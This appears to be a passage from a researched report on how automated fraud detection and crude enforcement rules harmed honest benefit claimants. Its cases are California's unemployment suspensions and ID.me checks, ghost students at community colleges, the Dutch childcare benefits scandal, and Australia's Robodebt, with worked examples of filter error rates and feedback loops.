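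One of EDD's most effective measures was a rule change in September that ended automatic backdating of PUA claims. This removed the large first payment, and fraudulent claims fell dramatically. EDD also restricted multiple claims from one address. Both changes also hurt honest people, such as a self-employed hairdresser who had waited months to apply or several unemployed adults sharing a flat.

### What a filter does when fraud rises

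In a simplified example, an agency receives 1,000,000 honest claims and 20,000 false ones in an ordinary year. Its filter flags 5 per cent of the honest claims and 90 per cent of the false ones. That makes 50,000 honest claims and 18,000 false ones, so only 26 per cent of the 68,000 flagged claims are false.

Then fraud rings submit 500,000 false claims. The filter still flags 50,000 honest people, but it now also flags 450,000 false claims. Its error rates have not changed, but managers might conclude that the software has improved because 90 per cent of its flags are now correct. The honest people it flags face a much longer wait. If staff review 2,000 claims a day, the queue takes 250 days to clear instead of 34. The thieves have made the agency's service less available to legitimate users, though they probably don't care about that.

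The filter also misses 50,000 false claims, and the agency may lower the threshold to catch them. Suppose the lower threshold flags every false claim but also 20 per cent of honest ones.

| False claims received | Honest claims flagged | False claims flagged | All flagged | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000, original filter | 50,000 | 18,000 | 68,000 | 26% |
| 500,000, original filter | 50,000 | 450,000 | 500,000 | 90% |
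| 500,000, stricter filter | 200,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 | 71% |
| 20,000, stricter filter | 200,000 | 20,000 | 220,000 | 9% |

The stricter filter freezes the claims of 200,000 honest people. Compared with the original, it flags three more honest people for each extra thief it catches. That might be acceptable if a flag meant a short phone call, but not if it means months without income. In the last row, the fraud rings have moved on but nobody has reset the threshold, and more than nine in ten of the people whose claims are frozen are honest. A learned model can do the same kind of damage where fraud was never common, as happened to Dutch parents who claimed childcare benefits.

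### Suspension on New Year's Eve

At the end of 2020 EDD hired Pondera, a firm owned by Thomson Reuters, to check nearly 10 million existing claims for signs of fraud. Pondera's software gave each claim a fraud score, and EDD stopped payment on the claims it considered suspicious. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2021) first put the number of suspended claims at 1.4 million, and later at 1.1 million. EDD gave the claimants no warning. Many lost access to their accounts on New Year's Eve, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*, and a month later hundreds of thousands still had no money. They had to prove their identity again, and so many tried at once that the process slowed further.

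More than 600,000 of the suspended claims proved legitimate, so at most about 45 per cent of the flags were correct, and the software had flagged at least 6 per cent of the honest claims it examined. A few of the 600,000 claimants may not have been entitled to the money, because they restored their accounts by proving who they were, and a real person can still lie about being out of work. But the count probably misses more legitimate claims than it wrongly includes, because EDD tended to treat people who never answered an identity request as fraudsters. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) points out that many of them had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply, while others may have given up after trying to send in documents.

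The same habit inflated EDD's $1.3 billion estimate of fraud in the regular state programme. The analysts thought the true figure might be as low as $100 million, out of $35 billion paid. They did not dispute that fraud in PUA was severe; the administration estimated it at $18.7 billion.

If the other 500,000 claims were all false and each paid $300 a week, giving people two weeks' warning would have sent thieves another $300 million. But it would also have let many of the 600,000 legitimate claimants keep their benefits while they answered, and EDD could have reduced the loss by warning only people whose employers had confirmed their jobs.

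KQED reported the analysts' finding that less than 1 per cent of callers to the state's call centres reached a member of staff. EDD told the legislature that it had disqualified 705,000 claims between the start of the pandemic and June 2021. The real number was at least 3.4 million, and EDD said it had understood the reporting requirement differently. In recent years, claimants who appealed against a denial had won about half the time. This suggests that EDD was refusing many people it should have paid, although, as with the appeals to online platforms, it does not mean that half of all denials were wrong.

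Claimants whom EDD had approved could still lose their money at the bank. Bank of America issued the prepaid cards that carried California's benefits. From autumn 2020 to mid-2021, it relied solely on an automated fraud filter to judge cardholders' reports of transactions they hadn't made, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Bank of America, N.A* (2022). The CFPB found that the bank knew or should have known that the filter would make mistakes. Cardholders who reported a theft could therefore have their accounts frozen. Federal regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*.

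According to *LAO Critical Of California's Unemployment Response*, a local news report, the analysts counted six million Californians whose benefits the state had delayed or improperly denied. These people had good reason to feel wronged, but the count does not show how many lost trust in the state, or for how long. The fraud gave EDD a pretext for much of this harm, but the agency chose to stop payments before investigating.

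### Facial verification and its critics

EDD also began using ID.me in the autumn of 2020. A claimant photographs an identity document and then takes a photo or video of their own face, and software compares the two. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, ID.me let EDD approve more claims automatically, which relieved the staff who had been checking details by hand, and it stopped thieves who had only a stolen name and number from claiming successfully. New PUA claims kept falling after ID.me arrived, but they had begun to fall when EDD stopped backdating, so the decline is weak evidence of how much fraud the face check prevented.

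Much of the criticism concerned ID.me's searches for each face in large databases. In early 2022 its chief executive admitted that the company had misled its clients by telling them that it compared each face only with the person's own document. A database search can find one thief who has claimed under 20 names, which comparing a face with one document can't do. But it also makes many more comparisons, so it has more chances to make a wrong match. If software wrongly matched two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, a search through a million faces would produce about ten wrong matches for each honest claimant. Privacy experts warned that these systems make errors, are biased by race and could be misused. The Internal Revenue Service dropped its plan to use ID.me for tax filing, then reinstated it with added safeguards.

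The analysts thought California had been right to adopt ID.me in an emergency, but advised the legislature to pause before making a private company's face scan a permanent condition of receiving benefits, and to ask for alternatives that were nearly as secure. They recommended rejecting the contracts to keep the Thomson Reuters software. Treating the software more harshly seems fair, because ID.me asked everyone for evidence, though it could misjudge a particular face, while the fraud score cut off people who didn't know they were suspected. An office where people could show their documents to a clerk would help those rejected by either system.

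### Students who do not exist

Community colleges are two-year public colleges that admit almost anyone and offer many courses online. A thief applies under a stolen or invented name, enrols in enough courses to qualify for federal aid and requests it through a form called the FAFSA. The college takes tuition out of the aid and sends the rest to the thief. Teachers and officials call these fake enrollees ghost students.

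California's colleges noticed the problem during the pandemic. The Los Angeles Times' *More than 65,000 fake students applied for financial aid* (2021) reported that the suspicious aid applications had appeared only at the state's community colleges, not its public universities. The colleges' chancellor's office estimated that about 20 per cent of applicants were fake in 2021, about 25 per cent in January 2024 and about 34 per cent in 2025, according to CalMatters (2025). Government Technology gives slightly different figures, with colleges detecting fraud in 20 per cent of applications in 2023 and 31.4 per cent of roughly 2 million in 2024. Better detection may explain part of any increase, as the head of finance at the chancellor's office suggested.

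The stolen sums are small by comparison. The chancellor's office put the loss at $13 million from March 2024 to March 2025, although the watchdog group Open the Books argued that it might be much higher. That is about $21 for each of the roughly 628,000 fraudulent applications in 2024. Most attempts evidently failed, but colleges still had to process them, and the fake applicants who got through took places in classes.

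RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025) describes a class at Pierce College in Los Angeles in which only 16 of the 40 enrolled students were real. If the class was full, the fake students could have kept out up to 24 real ones. In a letter asking for a state audit, Senators Ochoa Bogh and Niello complained that real students were losing places in oversubscribed courses and that teachers had to decide whom to drop. A teacher who drops everyone who is silent in the first week frees seats quickly, but also removes any real student who was silent because of a changed work shift. Nobody seems to have counted the real students who lost places in either way.

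Software that screens college applications has the same problem as the filter on benefit claims. Suppose it also flags 5 per cent of honest applications and 90 per cent of false ones. If 34 per cent of all applications are false, about one in ten flagged applications is honest. If the false share drops to 12 per cent, nearly three in ten are. A college therefore has more reason to check flagged applications by hand after it has reduced fraud than when fraud was at its peak.

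### Federal identity checks since 2025

In June 2025 the US Department of Education began requiring identity checks for certain first-time applicants. It flagged almost 150,000 suspect identities in the first week, according to Fox News' *University dean exposes the 'big scandal' in education today*. In April 2026 it added automatic screening to the FAFSA. Applicants whom the software rates as high-risk must show government identification and pass a live camera check, according to Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool* (2026). Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026) says that these checks affect only a small portion of applicants, and that colleges must still run their own controls and refer credible evidence of fraud to investigators.

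The U.S. Department of Education (2025) announced that its controls had prevented more than $1 billion in fraud that year. In June 2026, a federal official cited another $150 million from the previous couple of months, according to The College Fix's *Secretary of Education Linda McMahon hailed as 'anti-fraud warrior'*. Both figures estimate what thieves would have received without the checks. If they include everyone who started an application but never completed the identity check, they include some discouraged students as fraudsters, the same mistake EDD made. The department's announcements also blame the previous administration for removing safeguards, which gives the department a political reason to prefer a large number.

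California's community colleges provide independent evidence of some improvement. Drawing on the colleges' monthly reports, Echelman (2026), in *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid*, reported that fewer scammers were getting past their vetting. One district flagged about 12 per cent of applications as suspect in spring 2026, according to the version of the article on LAist. But colleges can't report fraud they never discover, so lower reported losses could also mean that the remaining thieves are better at avoiding detection. Administrators used to assume that bots, programs that fill in forms automatically, were behind most attempts. Some attempts now come from real people who impersonate students, using names, birth dates and addresses that were probably leaked or stolen. A person can answer a teacher's email or appear on camera more convincingly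 than a simple bot.

In a July 2026 memo, *Implementation of Required Digital Identity Verification*, California's chancellor's office told colleges how to carry out a digital identity check that is now compulsory (Ferguson, Hadsell and Hayward, 2026). The California State Auditor has taken up the senators' request and plans to examine whether the colleges' fraud tools could deny admission to legitimate students and how those students can prove who they are. The review could show how many real applicants the checks turned away, a figure that both the state and the federal government have left out of their announcements.

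## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

California stopped payment on at least 600,000 legitimate claims after thieves had stolen billions of dollars. Seven years earlier, the Dutch parliament had demanded strict enforcement after a far smaller fraud, in which gangs collected a few million euros in benefits. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and families are still living with the results. Some of the harshest rules predated the gangs' fraud, so the gangs are only partly to blame.

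### The Bulgarian fraud and the reaction to it

The Dutch tax authority also pays benefits towards rent, health insurance and childcare. In 2013 it was paying about nine million benefits a year to 6.9 million people, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer (2013), the lower house of parliament. It paid them as monthly advances and could not properly check a claim until the year ended and the necessary data arrived. It had to use the personal details in the population register.

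The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2013), a letter from the junior finance minister Frans Weekers, describes how a gang claimed benefits in the names of people it brought from Bulgaria. The gang registered them at Dutch addresses, which gave each of them a citizen service number. They used that number to get a login for government websites and open a bank account, then handed the login and bank card to the gang for a fee. This was data poisoning, because the claims relied on register entries for people who had not really settled in the country.

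Investigators in Rotterdam warned the tax authority in June 2012, but the public first heard of the fraud from a television programme on 21 April 2013. *Rapportage naar aanleiding van Toeslagendebat van 15 januari 2014* (2014) states that 805 Bulgarians owed €4.03 million, of which €3.05 million was benefits and €0.98 million was fines. The total excludes criminal cases, in which the authority could not reclaim money while the investigation continued. By February 2014 it had recovered less than a quarter of the €4.03 million, mostly by deducting it from people's new benefits. Members of the Tweede Kamer complained that Weekers had given them lower figures in January, and asked how much the gangs had taken in all.

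Politicians were furious. In the Tweede Kamer, Helma Neppérus, whose party was in government, said her group was "deeply shocked", and the opposition member Pieter Omtzigt said such fraud was an axe at the root of social security. Omtzigt cited €95 million in detected benefit fraud, a figure that probably covered much more than the Bulgarian cases. He later did as much as anyone in parliament to expose the childcare scandal. The following January, *Motie van de leden Klever en Tony van Dijck* (Klever and Van Dijck, 2014) asked the government to leave for Bulgaria the next day, recover every cent and admit no Bulgarians until it had done so.

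In 2013, the tax authority set up a team to pursue childcare agencies and other intermediaries it suspected of organising fraud. A law that took effect in 2014 made it easier to delay or refuse advances. Weekers resigned that January, after another anti-fraud measure, a limit of one bank account per claimant, had delayed many people's benefits. A parliamentary inquiry into the government's fraud policy later questioned a former tax official about the effects of both the Bulgarian fraud and the 2014 law (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

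But enforcement had begun to tighten before the television programme. Weekers's letter lists tougher fines and criminal penalties that he had already introduced, and the inquiry also asked about trouble with childminding in 2008 and 2009. The Bulgarian fraud probably sped up a policy that already had support. The gangs wanted money, and nothing suggests they meant to turn the government against its citizens.

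### How the risk model chose parents

From 2013 the tax authority used a machine learning model to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they were inaccurate. Inaccuracy is a much wider category than fraud and includes errors such as a missing signature. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the system using government documents and an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator.

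One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty found that applicants without it received higher scores, and called this racial profiling. A news article in the AI Incident Database, citing the newspaper Trouw, reports that dual nationality and a low income also counted as signs of risk. The two accounts of nationality differ, because someone with both Dutch and Moroccan passports has Dutch citizenship but also dual nationality. The regulator's finding on Dutch citizenship is better supported, because it had access to the authority's records. Either input would have directed checks towards families with foreign roots.

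The authority trained the model on earlier applications that its staff had judged correct or incorrect, and the model kept adjusting to new results. The model could therefore reproduce any bias in whom officials chose to check and how strictly they judged them.

An official reviewed applications with high scores but could not see what had raised the score, which weakened the review as a safeguard. Without a specific concern to check, the official could do little but look for any mistake. The authority suspended the parents' benefits and asked them for more evidence, often refusing to explain what was missing or wrong. It also had to show that its fraud detection recovered more money than it cost. Amnesty argues that this requirement rewarded staff for seizing money whether or not an accusation was true.

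### How much of the harm came from the model

Being checked could have serious consequences for parents because a small mistake could lead to a large debt. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and the authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove they had paid their full share was entitled to no benefit.

Suppose Samira's childcare costs €10,000 a year. She receives €8,000 in benefit and should pay the other €2,000, but she can document only €1,500 of that share. She has proof for 95 per cent of the costs, so a proportional rule would cut her benefit to €7,600 and she would repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay the full €8,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

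An invented example helps separate the effect of the rule from that of the model. Suppose the model sends 15 per cent of foreign parents and 5 per cent of Dutch parents for review, and one in five parents in each group has made a mistake like Samira's.

| | Average debt per foreign parent | Average debt per Dutch parent |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing repayment | €240 | €80 |
| Proportional repayment | €12 | €4 |

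Treating both groups alike would cut the foreign parents' average debt from €240 to €80. Changing only the rule and keeping the biased model would cut it to €12. In this example, the rule causes most of the debt, even though the inequality comes from the model.

Officials also did harm that did not depend on the model or the law. The anti-fraud team often stopped payments to all the parents who used a suspected childcare agency, without examining each family. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) sets out five criteria that the compensation scheme uses to decide whether the authority was biased against a particular parent. They include stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, demanding too many documents, and refusing money over the slightest irregularity. All five describe how staff treated people, and none mentions a risk score.

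Amnesty calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal, which is more careful than accounts that blame the families' ruin on the algorithm alone. Still, the model repeatedly sent more of the people its makers had marked as risky into a system that severely punished minor errors.

### The families and the fall of the government

The debts often ran to tens of thousands of euros, and the authority demanded the money at once. Amnesty describes unemployment, evictions, mental illness and divorce among the families. In one case the authority reclaimed benefits from a mother for 2007, long before the Bulgarian fraud became known, and for every year from 2011 to 2017. It deducted part of the money from her rent, healthcare and child benefits, and a court later called the result a snowball effect (Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder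 hebben geleden*).

The scandal became public in 2018. A parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. Rutte's party won the most seats in the March election, and he remained in office. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful use of nationality, and €3.7 million in 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that held more than 270,000 names. Both fines only moved money within the state, so their main value was probably the public finding of fault.

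### Compensation in 2026

The government first expected to compensate several thousand people. Almost 70,000 parents had received a full assessment by March 2026, and the government had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). About 60 per cent received the minimum of €30,000, and the average payment was about €40,400. The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion by then, more than 70 times the benefit fraud Omtzigt had cited in 2013.

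Many parents struggled to get their money. The compensation agency turned away 14,805 parents after a quick first test, but recognised them after the full assessment. Courts ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it missed the date in 79 per cent of those cases. This gave further evidence to people who already felt that the state ignored its own rules.

By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed for losses beyond the standard payment. The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to one by the end of 2027. SGH, a foundation that handles many of the claims, was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). That summer it had about 7,250 claims to process, which would take two years at 300 a month even if no more arrived. In October the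 junior minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, again wrote that the deadline was under pressure (Tweede Kamer, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026).

There is also a dispute about whether the state has paid the wrong people. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), NRC relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. The state had recognised many parents as victims because it believed the tax authority had stopped their benefits without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Government auditors later confirmed that accurate records of such letters existed. NRC's sources blamed politicians and senior officials who feared being accused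 again of treating citizens unfairly.

Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She said the records prove that a standard letter went out but not how a parent responded, and that a parent might qualify on other grounds. She refused to reassess everyone because it would be impractical and would frighten families who had been promised certainty. The figure of 20,000 is so far unproven, and without a reassessment nobody will find the right one. Even if NRC is correct, there were still nearly 24,000 recognised victims. In that case, the government would have erred first by demanding proof of every euro from parents and later, under the opposite pressure, by declining to look at evidence that it held.

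On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of the mother whose benefits it had reclaimed for many years. The court said officials could have foreseen the family's distress and should have considered the children's interests. It stressed that the case was exceptional, so other children cannot assume they will win.

### How a system can confirm its own suspicions

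A model trained on the results of checks learns only about people who were checked. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) explains the danger with an urn of red and blue balls, where each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the neighbourhood it stands for. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

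Suppose the urn starts with six red balls and four blue ones, and crime is equally common in both places. The police visit the red neighbourhood more often, find more crime there and add more red balls. Over time the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on the starting mix and early luck, so the police can't learn anything about crime from it. If crime is even slightly more common in the red neighbourhood, they eventually go there almost every day. Crimes that residents report themselves can slow this down, but Ensign and Friedler proved that they can't entirely prevent it.

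The remedy is to give less weight to a discovered crime when a visit to the area was more likely. If the police draw red with probability p, they add a red ball for a crime found in the red area only with probability 1 − p. For blue, which they draw with probability 1 − p, they add a ball with probability p. With crime rates a and b, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is then p × a × (1 − p), and the chance of adding a blue one is (1 − p) × b × p. These chances differ only in the crime rates, so the urn comes to reflect the real rates.

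Kristian Lum and William Isaac had tested the problem in 2016, in *To Predict and Serve?*, by applying a published policing algorithm to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. They compared the places it selected with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug use was spread across the city and roughly equal among racial groups, but the algorithm would have led police to target Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20 per cent more crime in the targeted places, the algorithm's confidence in predicting crime there rose steadily. This was a simulation, and Oakland's police did not act on it, but it used real police records that were biased.

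An outside gang can set off the same process in a benefits office. Suppose two groups of claimants each have a fraud rate of 5 per cent, and the office makes 1,000 checks a year, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. It divides each year's checks in proportion to the number of fraud cases it found in each group the year before. One year, a gang files false claims that add 20 cases to group A's total, and then the gang disappears.

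| Year | Checks (A and B) | Finds (A and B) | Next year's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gang | 600 and 400 | 30 and 20 | 60 to 40 |
| With the gang | 600 and 400 | 50 and 20 | 71 to 29 |
| After the gang | 714 and 286 | about 36 and 14 | 71 to 29 |

Even after the gang is gone, the split never corrects itself, although the groups are equally honest. After one year of outside fraud, the office makes 114 more checks in group A every year, and about 108 of those are on honest people. If the office also counts all the fraud it found in ten ordinary years, the split shifts less, to about 61 to 39, but the shift is still permanent.

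The office could instead compare finds per check. In the gang's year, the rates are 8.3 per cent in group A and 5 per cent in group B, so the office splits the next checks 62.5 to 37.5. A year later both rates are back at 5 per cent, and the office divides the checks equally. Checking some people at random would also help the office see what it was missing, although many of those checks would find nothing.

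There is no public proof that this happened in the Dutch model. A feedback loop was possible because the model was trained on the results of checks it had helped to choose. But the Bulgarian fraud probably added little false evidence to the childcare data. Only 309 of the 4,128 repayment demands in the 2014 report concerned childcare benefit, and most of the rest were for rent and healthcare. The gangs seem to have affected how parents were treated mainly through the politicians who read about them.

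### Robodebt, with no gang to blame

Australia had a comparable disaster without any outside manipulator. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare payments with annual income records from the tax office under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. People on benefits reported their earnings every two weeks, so the software divided their yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

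Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit stops at that income, the software calculates that she was never entitled to it and bills her for all 13 payments, or A$6,500. To escape the debt, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

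Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic written by the government, with no learned model, nationality input or poisoned data. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging would be unlawful unless legislation changed. When approving a settlement in 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from them. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

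In both Australia and the Netherlands, politicians wanted savings and a tough line on welfare, software flagged large numbers of people as suspects, and claimants had to prove their innocence to an agency that would not listen. This happened in Australia without anything like the Bulgarian gangs, so it might have happened in the Netherlands without them too. The comparison does not show how much difference the gangs made, because nobody knows what the Dutch parliament would have demanded in 2013 without the television programme.

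### Does distrust spread?

Statistics Netherlands' annual survey found that trust in the lower house rose in 2020 and fell sharply over the next two years. The government's resignation in January 2021 is one of many possible causes of the fall. Trust had risen as people rallied behind the government early in the pandemic, so some decline was likely once that mood passed. Parties also spent most of 2021 struggling to form a new government. The scandal was already well known when trust was rising, so it cannot explain the whole pattern. Trust in judges fell much less, although they had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. Perhaps most people blamed politicians, or did not know what the courts had done.

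The surveys also don't show whether people came to distrust other government software. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung studied how people generalise from such failures in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, reported in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023). In a typical experiment, people read about a mistake that either an algorithm or a person had made in a public service, such as allocating benefits. They then judged how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to fail at a similar task elsewhere. Participants generalised more from one algorithm to the next than from one official to the next, because they thought algorithms were more alike than people are.

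This supports a central part of the RAND scenario, in which citizens lose faith even in systems that nobody has hacked. It also suggests that the usual description of the Dutch scandal, that an algorithm ruined the families, may make people wary of every government algorithm, while a description that blames a harsh rule and unhelpful officials may not. But the participants read short descriptions and answered immediately, so their answers are good evidence of first reactions and much weaker evidence of what people believe years later or whether they stop applying for benefits.

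The Dutch government now has to fight fraud with tools that many people distrust. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported. The same month, Van Eijk (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Van Eijk (VVD) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, asked about a press report that a new Bulgarian fraud was larger than expected and that paying first and checking later still left the tax authority exposed. Thirteen years of suspicion towards claimants had evidently not closed that gap. A more direct remedy would be to check that someone lives at a newly registered address before paying the first advance. The authority could apply that check to every new resident without asking where they came from.
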